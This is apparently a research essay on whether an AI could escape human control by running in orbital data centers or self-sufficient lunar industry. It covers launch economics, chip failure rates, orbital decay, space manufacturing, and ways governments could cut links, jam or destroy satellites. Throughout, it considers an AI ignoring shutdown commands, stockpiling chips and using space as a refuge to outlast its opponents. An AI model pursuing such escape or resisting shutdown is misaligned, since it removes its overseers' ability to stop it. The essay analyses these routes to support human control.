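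Nvidia and SpaceX intend Kyber Galaxy for inference, so for the next several years an AI in orbit would probably be a copy of a model trained on Earth. If people stopped sending up new models, an orbital data center could keep running the old one and perhaps adjust it, since 72 GPUs are enough for modest retraining, but it would struggle to train a much better successor. The need for training on Earth is less strict than the need for chips, because in some newer training methods a model practices tasks repeatedly and learns from the results. Most of that work is inference, which separate satellites can do.

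### What launches would have to cost

Whether anyone builds a large fleet of orbital data centers depends mostly on the price of launching it. Forethought estimated how far that price would have to fall, and how many times SpaceX would have to reuse each Starship to lower it that much. Starship consists of a booster, which lifts it off the ground, and an upper stage called the ship, which continues to orbit.

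| Launch price per kg | How Starship might reach it | What would become competitive |
|---|---|---|
| About $1,500 | The price in early 2026 | Tests and demonstrations |
| About $250 | Ten flights per booster, with a new ship each time | Solar power in orbit, against off-grid power on Earth |
| About $100 | Ten flights for both parts | A whole orbital data center, against one on Earth |
| About $50 | Twenty-five flights for both parts | Solar power in orbit, against any current source on Earth |

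The number of reuses isn't unreasonable. SpaceX has flown one of its smaller Falcon boosters 33 times, and about 15 flights is typical. But those boosters never reach orbital speed, while a ship returning from orbit has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C. When Forethought published its estimates in May 2026, SpaceX had not yet recovered and reflown such a ship. In Nvidia's December announcement, Musk also described Starmind as dependent on full reuse.

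Cheap power would save only a limited amount, because most of the money goes on chips wherever they are. Forethought estimated that one gigawatt of computing over five years would cost $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion on Earth, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware. In orbit, the estimate was $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The two lower figures also assume that engineers can make the servers 17 and 54 percent lighter, respectively. At $100 per kilogram, orbit is only 5 percent cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth, so a slightly higher failure rate would eliminate the advantage.

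Glenn Canales, who writes about the satellite business, thinks the project will produce a pilot fleet at most. Canales (2026), *Starmind*, reports that four independent cost models put computing in orbit at about one and a half to more than three times its cost on the ground. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application, but his argument about launches rests largely on SpaceX's own figures. SpaceX told investors that it wanted to put 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit every year and that this would take thousands of launches a year. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought estimates could carry roughly half a gigawatt.

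Forethought also found that orbital data centers would cost about 30 percent more than those on the ground at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and the price in early 2026 was six times that. The two sides differ mainly over how soon SpaceX can fly ships repeatedly and get permission to launch far more often. Forethought considered orbital data centers unlikely to matter much before 2030 but said they might account for most new computing capacity at some point in the 2030s. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts in 2031, when data centers on Earth would have added perhaps 100 gigawatts. In its fast scenario, as much as 100 gigawatts is running in orbit by the end of 2030. The slow scenario looks much more likely, because SpaceX's ships have barely begun to reach orbit.

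### A fleet that nobody resupplies

Technicians on Earth replace broken chips every day. In 2024 Meta reported that a cluster of 16,384 GPUs had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Nobody can make such repairs in orbit yet, so a chip that fails there is lost for good. If SpaceX had 1,000 of these satellites, each with 72 GPUs, and launches to the fleet stopped, the fleet would lose computing power as its chips failed.

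Forethought assumed, largely from Meta's experience, that a fleet in orbit would lose 9 percent of its remaining chips each year. At that rate, half the chips would fail within about 7.3 years. The solar panels would lose 8 percent of their output each year, but they would start out 1.5 times larger than necessary.

| Years without resupply | GPUs still working | Share of the original 72,000 | Power available, as a share of what all 72,000 would need |
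|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72,000 | 100% | 152% |
| 1 | 65,500 | 91% | 140% |
| 3 | 54,300 | 75% | 118% |
| 5 | 44,900 | 62% | 100% |
| 10 | 28,000 | 39% | 66% |
| 15 | 17,500 | 24% | 43% |

The fleet as a whole always has more power than its surviving chips can use, so chip failures limit it more than the panels' declining output does.

The later rows are much less certain than the earlier ones. Meta watched its cluster for less than two months, which tells us little about chips that have spent ten years in space. If GPUs last five to seven years, as AI Impacts estimates, losses should speed up as the fleet ages. Some faults would also disable a whole satellite at once. Attitude control, the equipment that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way, accounts for about a fifth of spacecraft failures, and a satellite that can't face the Sun loses all 72 GPUs even if the chips themselves still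 work. On the other hand, there is no dust or humidity in orbit, and an AI that expected to be cut off from Earth for a long time could run its chips more gently to make them last.

The AI could also look for ways to do more with its remaining chips. Doing the same work with half the computing would make up for seven years of failures. That is quite possible, since researchers often find ways to run models with less computing. But people on Earth could use similar improvements, and they would have new chips as well. Forethought expects new chips to do 5 to 10 times as much work per watt every few years. If they improved fivefold in five years, the stranded fleet would still have more than half its chips working, but only about an eighth of the computing power of a fleet on the ground that had started out equal and replaced its chips.

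### Falling out of orbit

The satellites also need propellant. Even hundreds of kilometers up, a trace of air slows a satellite, so it has to fire its thrusters now and then to stay at the same height. It also fires them to dodge other objects, which a Starlink satellite does about 35 to 40 times a year. Starlink's thrusters are rated for five years, and Forethought expects orbital data centers to use similar ones. Thrusters often outlast their rating, and an AI could save propellant by dodging less often and accepting a higher risk of collision. It would still need tracking data to avoid collisions, and much of the data that satellites use for this comes from the ground.

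How long a satellite stays in orbit after its propellant runs out depends on its height. At 500 kilometers, it usually falls into the atmosphere and burns up within a few years. One with huge, light solar panels might take only months, because it meets more drag for its weight, especially if it begins to tumble. Solar activity also increases drag by swelling the upper atmosphere. A fleet without propellant at this height would therefore probably be gone within about ten years, whether or not its chips still worked. At 1,000 kilometers, the air is so much thinner that satellites can stay up for centuries. They would still be in orbit long after their last chip had failed, but without propellant they couldn't maneuver to avoid one another.

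An AI that wanted to be independent of Earth might therefore prefer the higher orbit, but radiation is much stronger there. Forethought estimates that a chip behind ten millimeters of aluminum would receive about 150 rads a year at 550 kilometers and 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year at 800 kilometers. When Google tested one of its AI chips, the memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, which the chip would receive in 13 years at 550 kilometers but in only one or two at 800. The chip had not failed permanently even at 15,000 rads, so it might keep working with more errors. Builders can also add shielding, which costs little compared with the chips. Still, the 9 percent failure rate is a guess about low orbits and may be too optimistic for high ones.

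In March 2026 SpaceX gave the FCC a sample layout with nearly a million satellites. About half would fly at altitudes between 686 and 744 kilometers, and the rest between 946 and 1,002. But Canales noted that the FCC has so far accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometers. The first Starmind satellites may therefore fly below that altitude, where radiation is mild but a satellite without propellant soon falls out of orbit.

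### A slow way to stop an AI

Refusing to launch replacements would eventually stop an AI in orbit, but by these estimates half of its chips would still be working after seven years, unless the satellites fell first. Halting the supply of chips to a data center on Earth takes about as long, but the building's owner can also switch off every rack at once. Moving to orbit would take away that and the other quick methods that involve power and cooling. SpaceX could still send its satellites a shutdown command, which would work just as fast if they responded. If they didn't, the people who ran the launch sites could only stop the fleet from growing and wait for it to wear out.

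How much a launch ban threatened an AI would depend on its plans. Losing 9 percent of its chips would hardly matter if it expected to achieve its goals within a year. But a ban would be a serious threat from the first day if the AI hoped to survive for decades or needed far more computing power than it had.

The threat of a launch ban would at least be easier to believe than the threat of a national blackout. A ban would cost SpaceX and its customers a great deal of money and could ground satellites unrelated to AI, but it wouldn't cut off the public's electricity, and the government could lift it at any time.

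A larger fleet would depend more on launches. If satellites last five years, a fleet of 100 gigawatts needs 20 gigawatts of replacements a year. In Forethought's slow scenario, a Starship carries a little under 4 megawatts of computing, so replacements alone would take about 5,500 launches a year, or 15 a day. No one could hide that many launches, and even a few months without them would leave the fleet far short of replacements. The new satellites would also need new chips, which Forethought expects to run short before rockets do. Unless somebody learned to make chips in space, the fleet would still rely on the same few suppliers as data centers on Earth.

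For now, SpaceX would be in the best position to withhold launches. Forethought found no rocket besides SpaceX's Starship that could supply a large fleet cheaply, and judged its closest competitors to be about three to five years behind. But SpaceX also owns xAI, so the US government might have to force the company to ground its own rockets in order to stop its own AI. China's planned heavy rocket, Long March 9, may fly between 2030 and 2033, and after that the United States might need China's help to enforce a ban. The ban would have to last the seven years it takes the fleet to wear out, which is almost two American presidential terms, and it would fail if either government changed its mind before then.

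## Whether machines could run an industry in space without people

A launch ban would become ineffective if machines in space could make everything they needed. An AI with its own mines, power plants and chip factories on the Moon or among the asteroids could replace its computers as they wore out. Engineers have been designing such industries since 1980, mostly to reduce launch costs. They found plausible ways to make almost every part except computer chips.

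### The last few percent

An industrial system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. Engineers measure this share by weight or by number of part types, and the two figures can differ widely. A lunar factory that made its own frames, panels and cables might produce 95 percent of its weight but a much smaller share of its part types, because the chips, sensors and bearings it didn't make are light and come in many varieties.

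Suppose a 100-tonne plant builds a copy of itself every year, and every copy does the same. At 95 percent closure, 5 tonnes of each copy have to come from Earth.

| Year | Tonnes of new plant | Imports at 95% closure | Imports at 99% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 2,560 | 512 |
| 15 | 1.6 million | 82,000 | 16,000 |

The imports double every year in both cases. Going from 95 to 99 percent closure cuts them by four-fifths, but they grow back to their earlier level in less than two and a half years. The plant needs imports from Earth until it reaches 100 percent closure, so whoever supplies the last few percent can halt its growth.

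Halting the plant's growth wouldn't shut it down. If it stopped copying itself and its parts lasted 20 years on average, it would have to replace 5 tonnes of parts a year, and only a quarter of a tonne of that would come from Earth. A 5-tonne store of the parts from Earth would keep it going for 20 years, after which it would need more.

Chips are unusually easy to stockpile because they weigh so little. The silicon in a large GPU weighs about a gram and a half. If a fleet of 72,000 GPUs lost 9 percent in a year, the bare silicon to replace them would weigh about 10 kilograms, although memory, packaging and circuit boards would add a great deal to that. To work, a ban on chip exports to space would therefore have to start before an AI had built up a stockpile, and even then a few smuggled shipments could offset years of the ban.

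### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory that would land on the Moon and copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a 100-tonne "seed" that robots would unpack over a year. Some would pave the site, and others would dig up soil for a chemical plant to separate into its elements. A casting robot would make molds for metal parts, and a roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. After the first year, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

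If each factory built one copy a year, their combined output would reach about 13 million tonnes a year in the 18th year. The team also gave a figure about 280 times higher, nearly 4 billion tonnes, which was roughly the industrial output of the whole world at the time. The increase comes from assuming that every machine on the site would help build the next one, with nothing lost to crowding or coordination.

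The team examined closure most carefully for raw materials. For each chemical element *n*, they calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process to make one kilogram of machinery:

*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ / (*E*ₙ*I*ₙ)

Here *O*ₙ is the element's share of the machinery, *I*ₙ is its share of the soil, and *E*ₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 93 percent. Soil from the Moon's dark plains is 6.8 percent aluminum but contains only 14 parts per million of copper. For a machine that was 40 percent aluminum and 2 percent copper, supplying the aluminum would take about 6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Supplying the copper would take about 1,500 kilograms, so a sensible designer would use aluminum wire instead.

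By choosing materials this way, the team cut their factory's needs to 18 elements and 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used would need about 3,000 kilograms. But the first 90 percent of the material took at most 14 kilograms of soil in every case they considered. They suggested it might be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95 percent and import the rest, which engineers call "vitamins."

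A factory that has the right elements still has to turn them into parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts. Proving that the seed could make them all would have taken tens of thousands of hours, so the team argued more loosely that most machines consist of common items such as bolts, springs and gears. They treated chip-making separately and allotted it 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts based on a private communication, although a table elsewhere in the study lists 3 tonnes.

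Every machine that makes parts also has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the design, explained when this would get out of hand. Suppose a factory begins with a list of *N* parts, and making each one requires, on average, *m* new parts that aren't yet on the list. Those new parts require others, so the full list is

*N* + *mN* + *m*²*N* + … = *N* / (1 − *m*)

The list doubles if *m* is 0.5, grows a hundredfold if *m* is 0.99, and never ends if *m* is 1 or more. Chip-making raises *m* because its equipment has many specialized parts that nothing else in the factory uses. Freitas and Zachary acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

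The NASA team made a good case that the Moon has the raw materials, but a much weaker one that a 100-tonne factory could make its own computers. Their design would also rely on Earth for the initial "seed" factory, probably for parts and materials it couldn't make itself ("vitamins"), and possibly for supervision. They thought it might be worth keeping a few people at the factory to deal with unforeseen problems, the kind of work Lee expects to be hardest for machines.

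### Starting with cruder machines

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) proposed landing 7.7 tonnes of equipment at the outset instead of 100. It would include diggers, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth would steer. This equipment would build a second generation of machines, two and a half times as heavy as the originals, out of poor alloys. Each later generation would build a better one, repeating the progress of industry since the 1700s but with the methods already known.

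| Generation | Who runs the robots | Electronics from the Moon | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People on Earth, or at a lunar outpost | None | Complete machines |
| 2 | People on Earth | Crude components, in a later phase | Finished electronics boxes |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | 90% | Chips |
| 4 | The robots, under close supervision | 95% | Chips, including those for the first lithography machines |
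| 5 | The robots, under loose supervision | 99% | The last 1% |
| 6 | The robots, almost entirely | 100% | None |

In the baseline case, a new generation arrives every two years and the printers run continuously. Rockets land 41 tonnes, and the industry ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. At half that rate of manufacturing, rockets land only 12 tonnes over about 20 years, but the industry ends up with just 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. If the robots take three times as long to assemble things, the landed weight rises to 83 tonnes.

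The baseline also needs printers that make half a kilogram of parts an hour. Printers on sale when Metzger and colleagues did their work made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, which could lengthen a generation to ten years. The team thought casting parts in molds would solve the problem.

They were clear that the industry would eventually have to make its own chips, because otherwise the weight of imported chips would grow exponentially along with everything else. But the percentages in the table are targets they chose as inputs to the model. They included 80 tonnes of construction equipment for building dust-free laboratories, but didn't work out how much the chip factory inside would weigh or consume. They expected that after a couple of decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. If they are right, the industry would need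 surprisingly few launches, but the model can't test that assumption.

They also left out the cost of developing the technology and of paying the operators on Earth. For the first three generations, the robots would be idle without those operators, so withdrawing the operators would be another way for people to stop the industry.

Nobody has yet landed the first generation of machines for such an industry. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the air on Mars, the first time a machine had extracted a useful material on another planet.

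### Doing without chips

A modern chip factory costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, called such a factory "totally infeasible" as part of a self-copying system. He therefore ruled out present-day computers and instead considered relays and vacuum tubes, the glass devices that computers used before transistors.

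Ellery concentrated on electric motors, because a system that can make motors can make drills, pumps, lathes and robot arms. His team's early 3D-printed motors performed poorly. One prototype had rough plastic parts that rubbed together too much, and a metal version turned only about once a second. A conventional design ran far faster, but the team had not yet printed a complete one.

Ellery (2022), in *Lunar Demandite*, examined whether the Moon could supply the materials in a typical spacecraft. Aluminum would make up 40 to 50 percent of the weight. Vacuum tubes would account for 12 percent, using nickel and tungsten from asteroid fragments in lunar craters and glass from lunar silica. The Moon is short of copper, sodium, carbon and the halogens, including chlorine, so a factory would have to find substitutes or keep recycling chemicals brought from Earth. Ellery concluded that all of a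 spacecraft's main systems were possible. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) extends the idea, arguing that lunar and asteroid material together would allow full physical closure as long as designers preferred simplicity to sophistication.

Vacuum tubes might be enough for a mining robot, but they wouldn't run a modern AI. ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945, had nearly 18,000 tubes and drew about 150 kilowatts. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 billion transistors. At ENIAC's power per tube, 80 billion tubes would draw almost 700 gigawatts, more than the average electricity use of the United States, and run thousands of times more slowly than the chip.

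An AI could still use an industry like Ellery's to make solar panels, radiators and frames to go with imported chips. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft that would similarly bring its electronics and solar cells from Earth and build much of the rest. Such a system can grow only as long as its chips last.

### What a chip factory needs

The process that Ellery favors for the Moon would produce silicon more than 99 percent pure. Chipmakers need silicon that is around 99.9999999 percent pure, which has up to ten million times fewer impurities. Refiners usually reach that purity by reacting the silicon with hydrogen chloride, distilling the resulting compound and converting it back to silicon. A lunar plant could do this with imported chlorine if it lost very little in each cycle. It would then have to grow the silicon into a single large crystal and slice it into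 wafers.

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on the wafers. ASML's most advanced models produce that light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each machine weighs at least 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed and over three times what Metzger and colleagues planned to land in their baseline. It has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. The factory also needs hundreds of other machines to deposit, etch, clean and inspect the layers of each chip.

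Space would make some of this easier. The advanced lithography machines and many of the tools that lay down thin films of metal work in a vacuum, which the Moon has everywhere. But workers or robots have to wash wafers in extremely pure water and coat them with light-sensitive chemicals, which requires pressurized rooms that lunar dust can't get into. The coatings contain carbon, and the etching gases contain fluorine. Lunar soil has only about 100 parts per million of carbon, though the ice at the Moon's poles has more.

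Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps over about three months. If each of 1,000 steps succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, 37 percent of the chips would work. At 99 percent, only about 4 in 100,000 would. A robot that was nearly as good as a human engineer might therefore produce almost no working chips.

A lunar factory could make simpler chips. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a garage, using secondhand equipment and materials from ordinary suppliers. Chips of roughly that complexity can control simple machines. Metzger and colleagues expected the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors than those from Earth but still be good enough for the work.

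A large AI model could run on older kinds of chip, but it would use far more energy. Nvidia's K40, a GPU from 2013, performed about 4 trillion calculations a second on 235 watts. The H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion on 700 watts, at a lower precision that suits AI, so it does almost 80 times as much per watt. Much of the improvement comes from better design, some of which a factory with 2013 equipment could copy. An industry that made its own solar panels might also build more of them to supply the extra power.

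Simpler chips therefore look like the most realistic way to reach full closure. An AI that used them would expand more slowly than rivals with the best chips from Earth, but nobody could cut off its supply. But even chips of the K40's generation needed lithography machines that only a few companies could build. No study has shown how small a factory for such chips could be if it also had to make its own equipment.

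### Cotra, Lee and the robots

The lunar studies largely assume that robots will learn to do the work. Cotra and Lee disagreed about how soon they would, even on Earth, where spare parts are easy to get. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years.

Cotra has since divided the path to industry without people into milestones, in another post for Planned Obsolescence. Machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they could produce something without people, however badly. They reach "parity" when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as it already would in chess. Today's machines have not reached adequacy in any major industry. For example, a farm with the latest tractors would produce nothing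 without people.

Cotra applied the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She expected AI systems to become adequate at research within a couple of years, reach parity about two years later, and reach supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical trades with far less practice than today's systems need. After that, becoming adequate at production would mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in charge of them.

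Lee and Cotra agreed that existing humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspected the problem was the robots' brains, which she expected to improve quickly, but Lee thought their bodies were also far behind. A human hand has a dense array of touch sensors and can judge how hard to grip, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs within days.

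Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million cheap, reliable robots. He had seen a similar delay with the sidewalk delivery robots of Starship, a company unrelated to SpaceX's rocket. The robots worked and seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them, but six years later they still hadn't.

Whether enough robots could be built within ten years depends on how many are needed. Cotra put current production of humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, they would make 5 million in nine years, which fits her guess that a self-sufficient AI population would need millions of bodies. Making Lee's 100 million would take more than 13 years at that rate. To make that many within ten years, factories would have to multiply their output by about 2.6 every year.

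If every robot wore out after a year, reaching 5 million working robots would take only one year longer, because most of a fast-growing fleet is new. If they lasted only a week, it would take almost seven years longer. These estimates assume that customers keep buying, but Lee's main worry was that nobody would pay for robots that kept breaking down.

Past forecasts give both Cotra and Lee some support. Metzger and colleagues relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted machines capable of abstract reasoning by about 2050. AI models can already reason this way in mathematics and software, decades earlier than he predicted, which favors Cotra. Full automation of factories has been slower. Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open an "unmanned" plant where robots would build robots, with 100 supervisors. Fanuc later ran robot production for up to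 30 days at a time with nobody present, but people still had to come back, which is much closer to Lee's picture of machines that do 99 percent of the job.

### What the engineers know

Like AI Impacts, Lee worried about unwritten know-how. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again.

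Cotra replied that companies would train AI systems on that knowledge while the experts were still around, because doing so would be profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes.

In 2023, TSMC delayed the opening of its first Arizona factory to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024, according to an executive, the factory's share of working chips was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The need for unwritten knowledge had slowed TSMC down, but the company transferred that knowledge to Arizona in a few years. It did so by bringing in people who already had the knowledge, so the example supports Cotra's first reply more than her second. An AI might catch up within a decade if it learned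 from willing experts, but it could take much longer if it had to start from textbooks.

The profit motive for automation is stronger in some industries than in others. Lee doubted that removing the remaining workers from a chip factory would make it run much faster. Cotra pointed out that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anyone who could automate the building and staffing of new factories would earn a fortune. She seems right about chips, but Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, noted that AI also depends on mines, freight and many minor components, where automation pays less. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take over those jobs without anyone having to automate each one separately, but that depends on how good the robots become.

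Cotra also considered a route without humanoid robots, in which highly intelligent AI systems might direct laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria are proof that something very small can make all of its own parts from common elements. Lee didn't rule this out but thought it might take decades. Neither could offer much evidence, and the possibility makes any confident date for self-sufficiency hard to defend.

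Ten years looks too short for machines to take over the entire supply chain, because they can't yet run any major industry alone. Lee's median of 50 years may well be too long, because it is based largely on robots with much weaker AI. Lee and Cotra agreed that the number of humanoid robots, their price and how often they break would change their minds. Cotra also wanted someone to count the people the AI supply chain needs today and track that number as it falls.

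### Earth first, most likely

Earth's industry already has full closure, in that the world economy makes all the machines that make its machines, as NASA's team observed. But it needs people to do this. An industry on the Moon without people would have to replace their work and also rebuild the supply chain, with scarcer materials and no nearby factories to supply parts. AI systems that could do both would almost certainly have been able to run industry on Earth first.

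Most writers expect robotics to advance on Earth before industry moves into space. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) allows several decades to establish a self-supporting space industry and relies on continued advances in robotics in factories on Earth during that time. In a footnote to *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra placed the move into space near the end of the process, when AI systems were approaching the physical limits of growth.

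There is one good argument for the reverse order. On Earth, nobody needs a compact factory that makes all its own parts, because buying them is cheaper. In space, every part a factory can't make has to come up on a rocket, and NASA's team expected this to push designers toward self-copying machines. But the argument weakens as launches get cheaper. If SpaceX reaches $100 per kilogram, sending 10 kilograms of silicon into orbit will cost about $1,000. A company seeking profit would build panels and frames on the Moon and keep buying chips from Earth. Anyone who paid for a lunar chip factory at those prices would probably want independence more than profit, and other governments should treat the project as a warning.

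An AI might also be able to run an industry before people let it run theirs. The Moon could then look attractive, since robots would do nearly all the work there from the start. But people would still have to launch tens of tonnes of equipment, operate the early robots and send chips for years. They might do this willingly, for profit or to get ahead of another country. Metzger and colleagues warned that the first nation to build such an industry could keep its lead in industrial power permanently.

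If AI systems became self-sufficient on Earth first, people could lose control before space mattered much, as Davidson guessed. Space would still give the AI systems room to grow. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, an industry that tripled every year after its fifth generation would use more energy than the United States within 11 years. Space would also give the AI systems a second location, so recapturing or destroying the factories on Earth would not be enough for people to regain control.

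A partial industry in space could provide that second location much sooner. At 95 percent closure, robots that make panels, radiators and metal parts and install spare chips from a storeroom could keep an AI running for decades. The industry couldn't grow for long, and its chips would eventually run out. But an AI losing a conflict on Earth might only need to outlast its opponents, who would have to go and disable the machines rather than wait for them to fail.

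## Whether humans could still disable computers in space

If an AI could keep running on spare chips in orbit or on the Moon, people who wanted it stopped could either wait for the chips to wear out or try to disable them. Thirteen countries have developed or are developing ways to attack satellites, according to the *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), an annual survey by the private Secure World Foundation. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes the arsenals of the United States, Russia and China as the most significant. In wars so far, armies have attacked satellites only in ways that leave them intact, such as jamming and hacking.

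Governments designed most of these weapons for a different purpose. Moscow originally wanted to destroy a small number of valuable American satellites, according to *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026), a history of Soviet and Russian weapons for low Earth orbit (LEO). An AI in orbit might run on a hundred thousand cheap satellites, and an AI farther out might be beyond the range of any existing weapon.

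### Cutting the links

The mildest method uses the ground segment, the stations, control centers and networks on Earth through which operators command satellites. Starmind satellites would reach the ground mainly through the Starlink network, so if an orbital data center ignored a command to shut down, SpaceX could refuse to carry its traffic. There is a precedent for cutting off particular users. Samson and Brett (2026) reported in *The Counterspace Surge* that when Russian troops began using Starlink in Ukraine, the Ukrainian government worked with SpaceX to get them off it.

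Refusing service costs little and harms hardly anyone except the company's customers. But like cutting a data center's cables, it isolates the AI without stopping it, and a sympathizer with a suitable dish might reconnect it. Isolation would seriously hinder an AI that needed to persuade, hire or hack people on Earth, but it would matter much less to one that could build what it wanted in space.

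If the operator wouldn't cooperate, a government could try to hack its ground systems. In 2022, hackers broke into the ground network of the satellite company Viasat and disabled thousands of modems across Europe, which cut off customers but left the satellite unharmed. Samson and Brett counted 161 cyber operations against the space sector during the war in Ukraine, up to March 2025. But a capable AI would probably guard its systems better than most companies do.

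Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, and SpaceX largely defeated the jamming by updating its software. Iran had more success in 2026 by jamming several radio bands and faking GPS signals, which made Starlink lose more than 80 percent of its data packets, according to Forethought. SpaceX reduced the loss to around 10 percent in some areas but did not fully restore service.

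Both countries were disrupting communications over a limited area, not disabling satellites. Jamming leaves no debris, but it can interfere with anyone nearby who uses the same frequencies, including pilots who rely on GPS. Radio noise has no effect on the lasers that connect satellites, and it could block the shutdown command. Jamming would work much better against satellites that switched themselves off when they lost contact, the cautious design that Leicht described, but anyone with enough jammers could then switch them off.

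### Reaching the satellites

To stop the computers themselves, someone has to damage or remove the satellites. Several governments have tested missiles for this purpose. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a panel discussion at a Washington think tank, Samson dated the first destructive tests to 1959 for the United States, 1963 for the Soviet Union, 2007 for China and 2019 for India.

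China's test destroyed a defunct weather satellite, and its military has since turned the missile into an operational weapon, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. In November 2021, Russia's Nudol missile hit an old Soviet satellite, producing 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and endangering the crews of two space stations, including Russia's own cosmonauts. Russia has tested Nudol around ten times with varying success, The Space Review reported. The United States has also hit a satellite in a very low orbit with a missile-defense interceptor, but in 2022 it promised to stop destructive tests of such missiles.

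Missiles can destroy satellites in low orbit, but most of the known targets were old and not maneuvering to avoid being hit. Tests of these missiles have also created 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation.

Another spacecraft can attack more discreetly by moving close to its target. The Soviet Union put such a weapon into service in 1978, and Russia kept it until 1993. In 2022, China's SJ-21 satellite towed a dead navigation satellite to a disposal orbit. In May 2026, Russia moved four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses for intelligence.

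A spacecraft that towed satellites away would create little or no debris, but it would have to tow them one at a time. Large changes of orbit also take a lot of propellant. Samson said that Chinese satellites that appeared to be practicing refueling used about six years' worth of propellant in a single maneuver. Samson and Brett found that France, Germany, India and Japan are interested in "bodyguard" satellites, which could protect other satellites from such approaches. An AI could presumably use them to protect its own satellites.

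Lasers and microwave weapons could in principle disable many satellites from one site without using up a missile each time. China has ground-based lasers that can damage satellites' sensors, and the U.S. Space Force thinks China could have lasers that damage satellites' structures by the later 2020s. Since 2018, Russia has deployed its Peresvet laser to five missile divisions to stop satellites from watching their launchers. But blinding an orbital data center would achieve little, because it doesn't need a camera to run.

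Evidence for stronger lasers is limited. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) cites reports of Chinese testing at five sites but gives few details of anything ready for use. In 1987, the Soviet Union tried to put a test platform for a laser weapon into orbit. The platform turned too far after separating from its rocket, fired its engines in the wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific.

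### What it would cost to shoot down a fleet

Forethought estimates that an interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars and a satellite costs a few million. Its estimates for whole data centers imply that a satellite with 150 kilowatts of power, like SpaceX's AI1, would cost about $5 million once launches cost $100 per kilogram. The table assumes that an interceptor costs $20 million and never misses.

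| Satellites | Computing power | Cost to build and launch them | Cost of one interceptor for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 gigawatts | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| 10,000 | 1.5 gigawatts | $53 billion | $200 billion |
| 100,000 | 15 gigawatts | $525 billion | $2 trillion |
| 1 million | 150 gigawatts | $5.3 trillion | $20 trillion |

At these prices, attackers spend almost four dollars for every dollar of damage, or almost eight if half of their interceptors miss. The US military benefits from the same cost advantage. *Seizing the Orbital High Ground* (2026) describes how it is spreading its work across hundreds of satellites in low orbit to make the system harder to knock out.

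But the comparison matters only if the owner can replace lost satellites. An AI under a launch ban couldn't replace them, so every loss would be permanent. Governments would then have to decide whether stopping the AI was worth the price of the interceptors, regardless of what the satellites had cost. Destroying 1,000 satellites would cost less than NASA spends in a year. Destroying 100,000 would cost about $2 trillion, which is about twice what the United States spends on its military in a year but less than 2 percent of the world's annual output. If the alternative were permanent loss of control, that would be well worth spending.

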